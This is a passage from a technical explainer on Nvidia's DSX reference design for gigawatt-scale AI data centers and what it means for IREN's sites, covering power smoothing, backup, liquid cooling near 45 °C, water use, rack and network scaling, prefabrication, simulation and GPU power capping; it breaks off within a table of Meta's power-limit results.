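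An operator that runs several jobs can also smooth its power demand by starting them at different moments. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) compared three ways of timing a group of jobs that drew about 15 megawatts on average. When the jobs ran nearly in step, demand swung by 4.73 megawatts from lowest to highest. Random start times cut the swing to 3.45 megawatts, which was most of the benefit, and carefully chosen ones cut it to 3.22. Staggering could help IREN where several customers share a site, but not where one job fills the whole building.

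DSX allows, but doesn't require, batteries on the site's 34.5-kilovolt system to absorb the slower and larger power swings that the racks' own equipment lets through. Nvidia leaves the batteries' size to each project. Nvidia's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories* acknowledges that few such batteries have run long enough to show how well they perform.

The batteries may have several uses that draw on the same stored energy. For example, if the site's operator has just discharged them to lower demand at the grid operator's request, they may have too little energy left to cover a fault. Nvidia therefore advises designers to prioritize these uses and keep some energy in reserve.

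### What DSX backs up

Engineers use N for the number of units needed to carry the load, so N+1 means one spare and N+2 means two. DSX uses a "four-to-make-three" arrangement for the rack's power shelves. In a 330-kilowatt rack, each of the four shelves normally supplies about 83 kilowatts. If one fails, the other three supply 110 kilowatts each and the computers keep running. This arrangement requires a third more capacity than the rack needs, while two complete sets would require twice what it needs.

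These spares protect against broken equipment. For grid failures, DSX gives the network core, which holds the shared network and storage, a UPS and standby generators with two spares. Nvidia's target for the core is 99.999 percent availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. The GPUs have no UPS, so a power cut can stop them immediately unless the developer adds batteries. Their cooling plant has no UPS either, and relies on the cold water already in the pipes until generators start.

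In Nvidia's example, the network core and its cooling account for 22.8 megawatts, and the GPU halls and their cooling account for 240 megawatts. Giving the GPUs the same protection as the network core would take more than ten times as much backup equipment.

Training can run with less backup power because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model. After an outage, the job restarts from the last copy and repeats the lost work. If all 110,592 GPUs in Nvidia's example worked on one job and saved it every hour, an outage would waste about 55,000 GPU-hours on average, plus the time to restart. A developer with a reliable grid connection might reasonably accept that a few times a year.

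Companies that use GPUs to answer customers have more to lose in a power outage, because a checkpoint doesn't help someone who is waiting for a reply. IREN planned full backup for its GPUs at Prince George, which is more than DSX specifies. Its contracts with customers will probably determine how much backup it installs at other sites.

Less backup can also cause trouble for the grid. A lightning strike or a fault on a line can make the voltage dip for a fraction of a second. If a large site shuts down in response, hundreds of megawatts of demand disappear at once, and the surplus can disturb the grid's voltage and frequency. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, is among the operators that require large loads to stay connected through such faults, according to Song and colleagues. Site batteries can help meet that requirement, as can the power rack's sets of four battery units, which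 supply 80 kilowatts for 60 seconds.

### Generating power on site

Gas engines, fuel cells or solar panels can connect to the same 34.5-kilovolt system as the grid supply and the batteries. Nvidia included local generation in its plans for the reference design in September 2025. In March 2026, it presented DSX Flex as a way to coordinate a site's demand with the site's own generators. The public overview treats on-site generation as optional and doesn't specify a fuel or size.

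The main attraction of on-site generation is that a data center can start running sooner. Song and colleagues estimate that building a data center takes 18 to 36 months and the grid operator's work takes 5 to 10 years, though they give a total of only 2.5 years for Dallas. A developer could run a site on its own generators until the grid connection is ready, then keep them as backup. IREN has less need to do this at sites where it already has grid capacity.

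Nvidia uses the term "bridge power" more narrowly, for batteries that carry the load while a site switches from one source to another or restarts after a blackout. Batteries alone can't supply a site for the months or years before a grid connection, because they need another power source to recharge them. They can still shorten the wait, since some utilities offer faster connections to sites that can reduce their demand when the grid is short of power.

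The swings are harder to manage without the grid. A large grid spreads a sudden change across many power plants, but on an isolated site a few generators have to absorb all of it, so the batteries and their controls become much more important. Nvidia's *BESS Self-Qualification Guidelines* (2026) set out tests for these batteries and require a supplier to show that its system can run a site in isolation, restart it from a complete blackout and move it between the grid and local power. The guidelines also warn that "passing qualification does not imply site-level stability", so the developer still has to study how the batteries, generators and GPUs behave together.

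## How does the design remove heat?

A rack that draws 200 kilowatts produces about 200 kilowatts of heat. DSX removes it with liquid that can be as warm as 45 °C when it reaches the chips. Nvidia says this lets a site run for most or all of the year without chillers, the large refrigeration machines that cool many data centers. That is plausible in a mild climate, but in West Texas, where IREN is developing its Sweetwater site, a data center would still need chillers on hot days unless it evaporated water instead.

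### Why air stops being enough

Air carries little heat for its volume. If it warms by 10 °C as it passes through a rack, each cubic meter removes about 12 kilojoules. A 10-kilowatt rack therefore needs a little under one cubic meter of air per second, a light breeze across the front of the cabinet. A 200-kilowatt rack would need about 17 cubic meters per second, a wind of roughly 45 kilometers an hour. Fan power rises with about the cube of the airflow, so the fans would use a lot of electricity.

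A liter of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as a liter of air for the same rise in temperature. Water flowing through a pipe about 5 centimeters wide can therefore carry as much heat as that airflow.

Nvidia has moved from air cooling to liquid cooling in stages. Some of its GPU servers still use only air, including those in IREN's contract to supply Nvidia. The Blackwell-generation racks use both. According to Lenovo, liquid removes 118 kilowatts of heat from a GB300 rack and air removes 18. The air-cooled part alone gives off more heat than a typical rack in an ordinary data center.

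Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the Rubin generation as completely liquid-cooled, with no fans in the system. The power shelves may be an exception, since Huntington and Tu describe liquid-cooled power equipment as arriving only in the generation after Vera Rubin. DSX sites also keep air handlers for support equipment and the rooms where people work.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

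The heat passes through two separate loops of liquid:

1. A metal cold plate sits on each chip. Coolant, a mix of 75 percent water and 25 percent propylene glycol, flows through it, entering at up to 45 °C and leaving at about 55 °C.
2. Vertical pipes called manifolds distribute coolant to the trays in a rack and collect it again.
3. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps this coolant and passes its heat to the building's own water through a heat exchanger. The two liquids never mix.
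4. The facility water carries the heat to a central plant.
5. Outdoor dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, release the heat into the air. Chillers help when the air is too warm.

The separation protects the cold plates from dirt in the building's much larger water system, but the facility water must be a few degrees cooler than the coolant. For example, a CDU that nVent sells for GB200 racks needs facility water at 41 °C to supply coolant at 45 °C.

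The flow a rack needs follows from a simple equation:

heat = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Water's specific heat is 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius, so removing 200 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 °C takes 200 ÷ (4.18 × 10), or about 4.8 kilograms per second. That is roughly 290 liters a minute. The glycol mix holds slightly less heat and needs about 300. Nvidia specifies at least 1.5 liters per minute per kilowatt for DSX, which is also 300 liters a minute for 200 kilowatts.

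Nvidia's example site has 384 GPU racks in each of its four halls. At 200 kilowatts per rack, one hall would need about 1,800 kilograms of water per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in 23 minutes. The actual flow should be lower, because the site's power budget allows at most 156 kilowatts per rack on average.

Nvidia recommends sizing the cooling beside the racks for the GPUs' highest power setting, but the shared facility loop only for their more efficient setting. This saves money on pipes and pumps. However, the facility loop might not remove heat fast enough if every rack ran at full power at once, so the operator has to limit the racks' total power.

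The amount of water that has to flow limits how large a single cooling plant can be. The cooling manufacturer Trane says in *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1 GW AI Factory* that one plant for a whole gigawatt is impractical because the pipes, valves and pumps would be too large. Trane instead divides the site into blocks of about 100 megawatts, each with pipes typically 48 inches across. At Trane's flow rates, water would move through such a pipe at about 2 meters per second.

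### Why the coolant is so warm

A dry cooler works only while the outdoor air is cooler than the water inside it. A chiller can cool water below the air temperature, but its compressor typically uses a watt of electricity for every four to six watts of heat it moves. Warmer water lets the dry coolers run without chillers for more of the year.

Vera Rubin machines can take liquid at 45 °C or cooler. That limit is not new, since Lenovo and nVent list the same temperature for Blackwell racks, and CoolIT Systems' *Warm Water Cooling and AI* (2026) dates engineering standards for warm water in data centers to 2011. Vera Rubin's main advance is to put nearly the whole rack on the warm loop. In a hybrid rack, the air-cooled part keeps chillers running on days when the liquid-cooled part could do without them, because air handlers need colder water than cold plates do.

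Warmer coolant has to flow faster because it can absorb less heat before it gets too hot. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* gives the flow and pressure a GB300 rack needs at each supply temperature. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those figures and the rack's 118 kilowatts of liquid-cooled heat.

| Coolant supply | Flow per minute | Pressure drop | Coolant return | Power to push coolant through the rack |
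|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 59 liters | 2.3 psi | about 55 °C | 16 W |
| 35 °C | 89 liters | 4.9 psi | about 55 °C | 50 W |
| 45 °C | 177 liters | 18.4 psi | about 55 °C | 370 W |

The coolant leaves at about 55 °C in every case. Raising the supply temperature from 25 to 45 °C takes about 24 times as much pumping power, but pumping power is still only 0.3 percent of the heat removed. Even if inefficient pumps doubled that figure, it would be small compared with the 20 kilowatts or more that a chiller might use for the same rack.

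### Would a site in West Texas need chillers?

When Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that Vera Rubin could run on 45 °C water with "no chillers", investors sold shares in companies that make traditional cooling equipment. CoolIT Systems responded that hot and humid regions still need chillers, and that dry coolers become less effective during heat waves above 35 °C, even in moderate climates. CoolIT mainly sells liquid-cooling equipment for racks, so it has less reason than a chiller maker to exaggerate the need for chillers.

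Nvidia's statements vary on how often a site would need chillers. Ali Heydari, its director of data center cooling, said that sites in some climates might need them for "maybe 1% of the year". According to Nvidia's more cautious design guidance, a site in Ireland should need some extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year and full mechanical cooling in the worst heat. The DSX example site includes chillers.

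Sweetwater is about 40 miles west of Abilene, which has long weather records. To supply coolant at 45 °C, a CDU like nVent's needs facility water at 41 °C. If the dry coolers can bring water to within 6 °C of the outdoor temperature, they can manage alone until the air reaches 35 °C. NOAA's *Abilene TX*, a climate summary from the US weather agency, shows how often Abilene was hotter than that between 1973 and 1996:

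| Outdoor temperature | Share of the year that was hotter | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| 35 °C (95 °F) | 2% | 175 |
| 36 °C (97 °F) | 1% | 88 |
| 37 °C (99 °F) | 0.4% | 35 |

So Heydari's 1 percent is roughly right for Abilene's older climate, if the equipment performs very well. If the gap between air and water were 10 °C instead of 6 °C, the limit would fall to 31 °C (88 °F), which Abilene exceeds on most summer afternoons. Hot exhaust from hundreds of neighboring coolers could lower the limit further.

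Some recent summers have also been much hotter. Abilene averages 19 days a year at 100 °F (38 °C) or more but had 66 in 2023, according to the National Weather Service. San Angelo LIVE!'s *San Angelo Records 40 days of 100-degree Heat this Year* (2026) reports that Abilene had already had 50 by early September 2026. If the temperature stayed above 35 °C for seven hours on each of those 50 days, the total would be 350 hours, or 4 percent of the year, without counting hours above 35 °C on milder days.

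If facility water returns at 51 °C on a 38 °C afternoon, dry coolers could bring it down to 44 °C. Chillers would then cool it to 41 °C, removing about 30 percent of the heat. But Abilene reached an all-time high of 45 °C (113 °F) on 21 August 2024, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Abilene Sets All-Time Heat Record* (2024). Air that hot can't cool water to 41 °C, so a site without evaporative cooling would need enough chillers for its whole load or would have to slow its GPUs.

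### How much electricity and water it saves

At a Texas site, warm coolant should cut the yearly electricity bill more than it cuts peak demand. The chillers might run for only a few hundred hours, but the site has to reserve power for them all year unless it can reduce computing on the hottest afternoons. This matters because Nvidia claims MaxLPS can fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same power budget, and the full gain requires a site that supports 45 °C cooling.

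IREN expects an average PUE of about 1.2 at Childress, which means cooling and all other overhead together would use about 17 percent of the site's electricity. Nvidia says cooling alone has historically accounted for up to 40 percent of a data center's electricity, but that is a poor baseline for a new site. Nvidia also estimates, without showing its calculation, that moving to liquid cooling could save a 50-megawatt site over $4 million a year in energy and water costs.

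The design saves water because its dry coolers evaporate none, and its closed loops need only their first filling and occasional top-ups. Many data centers use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. Nvidia estimates that these towers consume about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year. That is reasonable for a site that isn't always at full load, since removing one megawatt of heat for a year entirely by evaporation would take about 3.5 million gallons. At Nvidia's rate, cooling towers at a 250-megawatt site would use 650 million gallons a year.

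A data center in West Texas could also avoid chillers by evaporating water. In NOAA's records, the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature evaporation can reach, averages about 22 °C (71 °F) during Abilene's hottest hours. A cooling tower could therefore supply water well below 41 °C even then. Evaporating water, perhaps only on the hottest days, would use less electricity than running chillers but more water.

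All these savings are estimates. Nvidia's post gives no measured PUE for a site that runs on 45 °C coolant. Zero water use is a design value in both Nvidia's and Trane's plans, and IREN's PUE is a forecast. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes another reference design for Vera Rubin racks with 45 °C coolant, which its engineers validated only in computer models. A year of metered power and water use from a site running on 45 °C coolant would be much better evidence.

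### Leaks, dirt and loss of flow

Nvidia acknowledges in Nvidia's *Leak Detection* that liquid-cooled racks can leak. For its GB200 and GB300 systems, it uses sensors in the trays, along the rack's pipes and around the CDUs. The response depends on where the leak is, as Nvidia sets out in its instructions for connecting the racks to a building's controls:

- **In a tray:** the system shuts down that tray.
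- **In a rack:** it cuts the rack's power and closes the valves on both its supply and return pipes.
- **In a row:** it cuts power to every rack in the row and stops the row's CDU.

Nvidia's example site allows at most eight NVL72 racks per row. The last response would stop all 576 GPUs in a row that size, so a false alarm could be expensive too. When a sensor fault is suspected, Nvidia plans to send someone to inspect the sensor.

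Fouling is slower and harder to notice. Particles, corrosion or microbes can narrow the fine channels in a cold plate, so less coolant reaches the chip. For some of its liquid-cooled servers, Lenovo requires a 50-micron filter and treatment against corrosion and biological growth, and ties warranty coverage to water quality.

A loss of coolant flow leaves the least time to respond. One of Nvidia's liquid-cooled network switches holds 410 milliliters of coolant and needs 4.3 liters a minute, so the coolant passes through in under six seconds. If it enters at the 45 °C limit, it can warm by up to 10 °C. If the flow stopped while the switch stayed at full power, the coolant would keep warming at nearly 2 °C per second. GPU trays work at similar temperatures, so they probably also have only seconds before the chips must slow down or shut off. DSX includes a spare CDU in each group partly for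 this reason.

If a chiller stops but the pumps keep running, the water already in the pipes provides more time. Trane's chillers take 43 to 76 seconds to restart after losing power. In 76 seconds, a 100-megawatt block would warm 360 metric tons of water by 5 °C, and about 310 meters of 48-inch pipe holds that much. A DSX site needs less of this stored cooling in a complete power cut because the GPUs stop too. A brief voltage dip that stops the chillers but not the GPUs could be harder to handle.

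### What DSX fixes and what it leaves open

DSX standardizes the cooling most closely near the chips. Nvidia's public overview and hardware manuals give these values:

| Interface | Nvidia's requirement |
|---|---|
| Coolant supply | Designed for 45 °C |
| Coolant flow | At least 1.5 liters per minute per kilowatt |
| CDUs | Liquid-to-liquid, with one spare per group |
| Coolant return, for the network switch | No more than 55 °C |
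| Pressure, for the network switch | 2.4 bar normally, 5 bar in a fault |
| Connectors, for the network switch | UQD04 quick-release couplings |
| Filtration, for the network switch | 25 to 50 microns |

The switch's limits may differ from those for GPU trays, whose full specifications are available only to Nvidia's partners. According to Nvidia, DSX Exchange standardizes the format of messages that report a leak in a rack and whether the rack's liquid supply is shut off.

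Developers choose the CDU manufacturer, the pipe sizes and the number of chillers to suit their site. They can also depart from Nvidia's waterless example. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a competing set of plans for the same racks, includes cooling towers. Knowing that a site uses Vera Rubin machines is therefore not enough to tell how much water it will consume.

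## How are racks, networks and buildings repeated until they make a gigawatt?

Nvidia's DSX design reaches a gigawatt by repeating a few standard groups of equipment. It puts 72 GPUs in a rack, 16 racks in a "scalable unit", up to 24 units in a data hall and four halls in a building. With its cooling, one building draws about 263 megawatts, so four would draw just over a gigawatt. The number of GPUs a gigawatt can support depends mostly on how much power each rack may use. A reasonable range is 190,000 to 300,000, or more than 400,000 if software keeps the GPUs below full power.

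### From one GPU to a campus

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 18 computer trays with four GPUs each, and nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs. Nvidia says the rack weighs roughly 4,000 pounds and has 1.3 million components. The cloud companies CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were running these racks by July, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026).

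A scalable unit consists of one enclosed aisle of GPU racks and another of support racks, which hold equipment such as network switches. Nvidia's example building has 96 scalable units and 1,536 GPU racks, or 16 GPU racks per unit. Builders combine several scalable units with their own cooling equipment into a deployment unit. Siemens's reference design for DSX has four scalable units in each deployment unit.

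| Level | Contents | GPUs | Power | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | One Rubin processor | 1 | About 3 kW, with its share of the rack | 3.6 terabytes per second to other GPUs in the rack |
| NVL72 rack | 18 computer trays | 72 | Up to 227 kW | 260 terabytes per second in total, over copper |
| Scalable unit | 16 GPU racks | 1,152 | 3.2 MW of IT load | Optical fiber between racks |
| Deployment unit | 4 scalable units | 4,608 | 13 MW of IT load | Optical fiber |
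| Data hall | 24 scalable units | 27,648 | 60 MW with cooling | Optical fiber to a central set of switches |
| Building | 4 halls and a network core | 110,592 | 263 MW with cooling | Fiber runs of up to 500 meters |
| Campus | 4 buildings | 442,368 | 1,051 MW with cooling | Longer links between buildings |

The campus row is Nvidia's example multiplied by four. The power figures for the scalable and deployment units come from Siemens, whose design gives each GPU more power than Nvidia's example. Nvidia's standard hall has 18 units, and the 24-unit version relies on Nvidia's MaxLPS power software.

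Sites have grown quickly. A 2025 design for GB300 racks, described by Converge Digest, put up to 1,152 GPUs in a whole data hall, while DSX puts that many in one scalable unit. Other manufacturers define their units differently. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a unit of only eight racks, so a count of units is of little use without the number of GPUs in each.

Repetition lets engineers design the wiring, pipes and cable routes for one unit and reuse that design in others. It also lets a developer open one hall and earn money from its GPUs while crews build the next.

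### How many GPUs fit in a gigawatt?

Nvidia gives two power figures for a Vera Rubin rack, 330 and 227 kilowatts. The higher figure is probably the most that the rack's power shelves can supply. Its liquid-cooled copper bars carry up to 5,000 amperes, which is only 270 kilowatts at 54 volts. The lower figure is Nvidia's planning value for a rack with its GPUs at their highest power setting, so it is better for this calculation. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, gives a range of about 190 to more than 230 kilowatts.

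The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the site's gross power by its PUE to find the IT load.
2. Subtract the power for networking, storage and other support equipment.
3. Divide what remains by the power of one rack.
4. Multiply the number of racks by 72.

The table shows three cases. All three assume that the gigawatt is gross power, that every GPU is in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and that the operator keeps no power in reserve. They exclude the separate racks of inference chips that Nvidia sells to work alongside its GPUs. Including those racks would leave less power for the GPU racks.

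| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross power | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Assumed PUE in the hottest hours | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| IT load | 714 MW | 800 MW | 870 MW |
| Assumed share for networking, storage and support | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Power for GPU racks | 607 MW | 720 MW | 800 MW |
| Assumed power per rack | 227 kW | 227 kW | 190 kW |
| GPU racks | 2,670 | 3,170 | 4,210 |
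| GPUs | 193,000 | 228,000 | 303,000 |

The low case uses a PUE of 1.4, IREN's upper limit for Childress. The 10 percent for support equipment is a guess based on Nvidia's example, where the network core and its cooling use about 9 percent of the site's power and the scalable units also have support racks.

Published designs give a similar range. Supermicro allows 5 megawatts for every 1,152 GPUs, or 230,400 GPUs per gigawatt, which is almost the same as the middle case. Siemens's example has 32 scalable units and an IT load of about 103 megawatts. If each unit has 16 racks, as in Nvidia's design, and the PUE is 1.25, that comes to 286,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

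Nvidia's own example has many more GPUs per gigawatt, about 421,000. At 227 kilowatts each, its 1,536 racks would need 349 megawatts, a third more than the entire site draws, so they can't all run at full power at once.

If IREN's 5 gigawatts are gross power and IREN filled every site with these racks, the sites would hold about 1.1 million GPUs in the middle case, 1.0 million in the low case and 1.5 million in the high case.

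### Three networks and the shape of the building

Inside a rack, GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's fastest network. It uses about 5,000 copper cables totaling just over two miles, so the average cable is about 65 centimeters long. At NVLink's speeds, a signal in copper fades within a few meters, which is one reason Nvidia packs so many GPUs into one rack. Nvidia plans to extend NVLink across eight racks, or 576 GPUs, by adding optical links.

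A second network connects the racks over optical fiber. Nvidia calls it the Cluster Interconnect Network, and training jobs use it to combine results from thousands of GPUs. Such networks usually have two layers of switches, called leaves and spines. Each GPU connects to a leaf, and each leaf connects to every spine, so data passes through at most three switches between any two GPUs.

The number of ports on a switch limits how large a two-layer network can grow. In NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a design for an earlier generation, 4,608 GPUs need 64 leaves, 36 spines and 9,216 cables. Each leaf uses 72 ports for GPUs and 72 for spines. A spine with 144 ports can reach at most 144 leaves, so the network can serve at most 144 × 72 = 10,368 GPUs. In general:

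largest two-layer network = (ports per switch)² ÷ 2

A larger cluster needs either switches with more ports or a third layer of switches, which adds cost and delay. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch can divide its capacity into 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second. With each lane as a port, the formula gives 131,072 GPUs, enough for the example building's 110,592. One lane is slow for a GPU, so designers run several of these networks in parallel and spread each GPU's traffic across them.

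Nvidia offers the cluster network in fixed sizes, the largest being 64 and 128 scalable units. A site between two sizes should use the larger one, so the 96-unit example needs the 128-unit version, which has room for a third more GPUs than the building holds. A gigawatt site in the middle case would have about 198 units, more than the largest listed size, so it would probably have to run as two or more clusters.

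The cluster network also limits the building's shape, because its fiber links can be at most 500 meters long. The example building covers 972,500 square feet, or about 90,000 square meters. If it were 150 meters wide, it would be 600 meters long, too long for a fiber link to connect switches at one end to GPUs at the other. Nvidia puts the spine switches in the middle, with data halls on both sides. Where a single-story building would still be too long, Nvidia arranges the same modules in an H, which brings the far corners closer to the center.

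A third network links separate buildings. Nvidia's example site covers 157 acres, so if the sites were square, the centers of two neighboring ones would be about 800 meters apart, too far for the ordinary cluster links. Longer-range optical equipment costs more, and developers usually install less capacity between buildings than inside them. A training job that spans two buildings may have to exchange results less often or wait longer for them. This matters most to companies that want to train one model across a whole campus. IREN rents GPUs to several customers and can often house each one in a single building.

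### What a factory can assemble in advance

Connecting thousands of pipes and cables on a construction site is slow because crews get in one another's way and find faults late. In a factory, workers can build the same module repeatedly and test it before delivery.

Vertiv's OneCore Rubin DSX applies this to the whole building. Vertiv's *Converged physical infrastructure for NVIDIA Vera Rubin DSX AI factories* lists designs of 12.5, 50, 125 and 250 megawatts, which a developer can combine to reach up to a gigawatt. The smallest is close in size to one of Siemens's 13-megawatt deployment units, and the largest is about the size of Nvidia's example building.

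The factory assembles the power and cooling equipment and the modules for the computer rooms. Crews then install them inside a steel shell that Vertiv also supplies, according to Converge Digest's *Vertiv Launches OneCore Prefabricated Platform for 50 MW AI Data Centers*. The shell stands on a solid concrete slab, which suits two-ton racks, instead of a raised floor.

Much of the work still happens on site. The developer has to get permits, level the ground, pour the slab, build the substation and drainage, and bring in the grid connection. Crews have to join the modules' pipes and cables, fill and clean the cooling loops, install the racks, and test everything together.

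Vertiv estimates that its OneCore system cuts the initial design from 30 days to 3, and the on-site installation of power and cooling from 90 days to 45. If a site starts producing as soon as those two steps are complete, as Vertiv assumes, a OneCore site would run for 317 days of its first year, 29 percent more than the 245 days for a conventional site.

Vertiv labels all of these results "modeled". The calculation excludes time spent making the modules, getting permits, connecting to the grid and waiting for GPUs. If a site must wait 18 months for its substation, finishing the cooling 45 days earlier may not bring it online any sooner. GIXtools' *Vertiv launches one-day installation package for AI data center systems* gives an even faster figure, but the "one day" refers to installing the computing equipment after most of the other work is complete.

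### Testing a site before construction

A digital twin lets engineers look for mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. They start with the equipment suppliers' digital models, which Nvidia calls SimReady. Each model combines an object's 3D shape with information about how it behaves, so engineers can check whether a pump fits in the room and whether it can push enough water through the pipes.

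Different specialists then test the same design. Nvidia expects electrical engineers to use ETAP to calculate how power flows, what happens during a fault and when each breaker should open. Mechanical engineers use Cadence's software to calculate temperatures and airflow. If a designer moves four racks to another row, ETAP can show whether the row's cables will overload, and Cadence can show whether its cooling will keep up.

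The heat test in the blueprint's sample site simulates air in the hot aisle behind the racks. The test is more useful for Blackwell racks, which are partly air-cooled, than for Vera Rubin racks.

DSX Air tests the network and its software by running the setup programs on virtual copies of the switches, network adapters and cables. Staff can check whether every machine gets the right address, whether the network reroutes traffic around a broken switch, and whether one customer can reach another's data. They can correct the configuration and repeat the test while the real machines are still on order.

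Nvidia says customers have used DSX Air to cut the time before a new site produces its first output from "weeks or months" to "days or hours". It gives no measurements, no starting point and no number of sites. The companies that use DSX Air have published little more:

- **CoreWeave:** Nvidia reports that this cloud company shortened its validation time by rehearsing before delivery, but gives no figure.
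- **Siam.AI:** Nvidia says this Thai cloud company adopted its recommended practices "well ahead of schedule", again without a number.
- **Armada:** In Armada's *NVIDIA DSX Air*, this computing company says simulation shortens customers' trials from months to weeks. It still plans a second trial on real hardware.

IREN is trying the same method. On 1 June, BE Networks' *High fidelity simulation environment will help validate large NVIDIA GPU AI infrastructure* (2026) announced that the two companies would use DSX Air to test the network for more than 50,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs before installing it. The announcement described planned work, so it isn't evidence that IREN saved time.

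Simulation probably saves time, because configuration errors are common and a virtual network can reveal many of them. But it can't reveal physical faults such as a dirty fiber connector, a cracked cold plate or a GPU that fails only when hot. In the leaf-and-spine pattern above, a building with 110,592 GPUs has at least 221,000 cables, so if one in a thousand were faulty, crews would have to find and replace more than 200. DSX Air models the network's logic, so engineers still have to measure the network's speed under a full training load on the real machines.

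A twin is also only as accurate as its data. If a contractor moves a pipe and nobody updates the model, later tests will use a layout that doesn't match the building.

### Fitting new racks into an old building

A data center's shell and grid connection can last for decades, but Nvidia introduces new hardware about once a year. It now builds its racks to a common standard called MGX, so successive generations have similar dimensions and connections. They can also use the same 45 °C coolant. Power per rack keeps rising, however:

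| Rack | Power | When it ships |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | About 120 kW | Since 2024 |
| GB300 NVL72 | Up to 142 kW | Since 2025 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | About 190 to 230 kW | Since 2026 |
| Kyber | 600 kW as announced in 2025 | Planned for 2027, possibly 2028 |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "each rack is 600kW" when he announced the Kyber rack in March 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. That figure may be out of date, because the version Nvidia showed in 2026 seemed to have half the GPU density, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. He noted that it was unclear whether the rack now draws about 300 kilowatts.

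The date is also in dispute. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Kyber had slipped to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). The firm blamed the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the computer trays to the switch trays. 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* says the board has 78 layers and that replacing it would take more than 20,000 copper cables. SemiAnalysis also said Nvidia had dropped a stopgap that placed two current racks back to back, because customers objected to its odd layout and difficult maintenance. Nvidia denied the delay and said its plans were unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*).

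Newer racks draw more power each, so a row with a fixed power supply can run fewer of them. A row built for eight GB300 racks at 142 kilowatts each can supply 1,136 kilowatts, enough for only five Vera Rubin racks at 227 kilowatts each. The other three positions would stay empty unless the owner installed heavier cables and more cooling for the row. A row built for eight Vera Rubin racks could power only three Kyber racks at 600 kilowatts each.

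The equipment farthest from the chips is therefore the easiest to keep. The substation, the 34.5-kilovolt cables and the outdoor coolers serve the site's total load, which stays the same when the racks are replaced. The 480-volt wiring, the pipes along each row and the coolant distribution units are more likely to need replacing. At DSX's minimum flow, a 227-kilowatt rack needs about 340 liters of coolant per minute and a 600-kilowatt rack needs 900. Network switches are usually replaced along with the GPUs, although the fiber between halls can often stay.

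Some improvements reduce the demands on the building. Vera Rubin racks store 400 joules per GPU to smooth power swings, about six times as much as GB300 racks. That should let the racks absorb more of the slower swings that would otherwise reach the site's batteries.

Nvidia advises developers to build the space, wiring, cooling and network for the largest number of GPUs they expect, then install only what the first customers need. This avoids rebuilding a working hall later, but the developer pays early for capacity that may sit idle. The developer must also guess how much power future racks will draw. A hall designed in late 2026 for equipment arriving in 2028 could reasonably be planned for 230, 300 or 600 kilowatts per rack, and each would need different cables and pipes.

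## Can software get more computing from the same power, or cut demand when the grid is short?

Operators can use Max-Q software, now part of MaxLPS, to fit more GPUs within a site's fixed power supply by running them at less than full power. They can also use DSX Flex software to cut the site's demand for a few hours when the grid is short of power.

Software can do both. Max-Q can realistically get about 10 percent more training output from the same power, but only if the operator buys more GPUs. Nvidia reports larger gains for inference but has described those tests only briefly. In trials, AI clusters have cut their power demand by 25 to 40 percent, but the clusters in the best-documented trials drew less power than a single Vera Rubin rack.

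### Why a slower chip does more work per watt

The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock frequency times the square of its voltage. A faster clock also needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, switching power grows with the cube of clock speed, so a chip slowed to 95 percent of its top speed would use about 86 percent (0.95³) as much switching power.

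Some work runs just as fast on less power, because GPUs spend part of their time fetching data from memory or waiting for the network, and a slower clock makes little difference to either. Meta's paper *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that a GB200 GPU reads its memory just as fast at 1,000 watts as at its 1,200-watt maximum. At 800 watts, memory speed was 15 percent lower.

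Lowering the limit too far is wasteful, because the chip and its server use some power however little they compute. Tests in *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) showed that the most efficient setting varies with the GPU and the program.

As an illustration, suppose an operator has 100 megawatts for GPUs that use 1 kilowatt each at full power, and that at 85 percent power they keep 95 percent of their speed:

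- At full power, the site runs 100,000 GPUs and produces 100,000 units of work.
- At 85 percent power, it can run 100,000 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 117,600 GPUs, which produce 117,600 × 0.95 ≈ 111,800 units, or 12 percent more.
- If the operator lowers the power but doesn't buy more GPUs, output falls to 95,000 units and 15 megawatts go unused.

The operator in this example buys 18 percent more GPUs to get 12 percent more work, so each unit of work needs about 5 percent more GPUs. That makes sense when the operator can't get a larger grid connection, but it isn't worth it where electricity is plentiful, because GPUs cost far more than the power they use.

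Meta faced this choice when it planned a 150-megawatt site for GB200 GPUs. Its engineers simulated large training jobs at several power limits:

| Power limit per GPU | Speed of each GPU | Output of the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

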